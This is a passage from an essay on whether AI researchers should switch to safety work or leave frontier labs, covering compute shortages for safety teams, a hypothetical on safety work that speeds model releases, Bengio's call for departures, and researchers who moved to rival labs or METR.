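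The biologists who stopped working towards mirror bacteria could turn to other absorbing work, which probably made stopping easier. If the appeal of a challenge is mainly its difficulty, AI researchers should be able to switch too. But safety research may be less satisfying day to day, because its goals are often vague and success is hard to recognise. No known study has followed capabilities researchers who moved into safety to see whether they stayed, or whether they became more cautious.

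Researchers who are moved into safety work may still look forward to the next large training run, almost as eagerly as the people who designed it, because the most interesting safety questions often concern the newest models. Experiments on those models also need a lot of computing power. In 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", Lawfare reported.

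Some safety work also makes models more capable, or at least more useful. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in many situations, but it is also easier to sell and to trust with AI research. Kroll and colleagues complain that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functioning. Safety work of this kind could backfire. Suppose, hypothetically, that each new model carries a 5% chance of disaster and safety research cuts that to 4%. If the research also lets a lab release two models in the time it would have taken to release one, the chance of disaster over that period rises to about 7.8%.

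The example assumes that safety work speeds up releases. If the lab would have released two models anyway, the same research lowers the total risk from about 9.8% to 7.8%. Studies that reveal a model's dangerous abilities may even slow a release. But a researcher can't tell helpful projects from harmful ones by their difficulty, because both kinds can be equally absorbing. Someone has to choose safety projects for their effect on the danger, and a person who most wants an interesting puzzle may be the wrong one to do it.

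### Leaving or staying

In his October 2026 letter, Bengio called on safety-minded people to leave frontier labs, arguing that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough. He acknowledged reasons to stay, above all that insiders have access to far more information and resources. He rejected the argument that each company must win the race because only it would use the technology responsibly, since he thinks no company is ready to build it safely. Bengio also had an interest in the outcome, as he told readers that LawZero lacked "people like you".

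The usual argument against leaving is that departures leave less cautious people in charge. The Next Web described a similar trap for labs, in which stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". Individual researchers can reason the same way. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous run. If 20 of them leave and the lab replaces them with people who would not object, the share who would object falls from 40% to 20%.

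OpenAI's history supports both sides. In May 2024 Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left, and Lawfare reported that OpenAI dissolved their team almost at once, as people who argue for staying would predict. But the team had already struggled to get the computing power it needed, so its presence had not given it much influence. Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov among the others who left. The July 2026 letter lists Leike, Kirchner and Markov as Anthropic employees and Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, so these cautious researchers stayed in the industry and took their skills to OpenAI's competitors.

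The argument for staying is weaker for capabilities researchers than for safety researchers, whose departure may remove a check on the lab. When a capabilities researcher leaves, the lab is less able to build the next model, and if they are hard to replace, its work slows down. Coxon, who did capabilities research, left the industry altogether.

His resignation also suggests that employees who leave and those who stay can strengthen each other's dissent. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time, as Nolan pointed out, important colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed. His resignation gave them an occasion to speak, and their agreement showed that the warning was not just one unhappy employee's opinion. It is impossible to know how much of the attention that followed was due to their support and how much to the timing.

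In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he left for METR, the independent evaluator, because competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety. METR has staff with access inside Anthropic, so moving there doesn't have to mean giving up the subject or all contact with the newest models.

Such jobs could matter a great deal if fascination is part of what keeps people at the labs. Someone who loves the work has a motive to accept the argument that a less cautious person would take their place, whether or not it is true. They would also give up more by following Bengio's appeal than a colleague who finds the work dull would. They would give up less if they could move to an equally absorbing job outside the labs, though there are too few such jobs for most of the people who signed the July letter.
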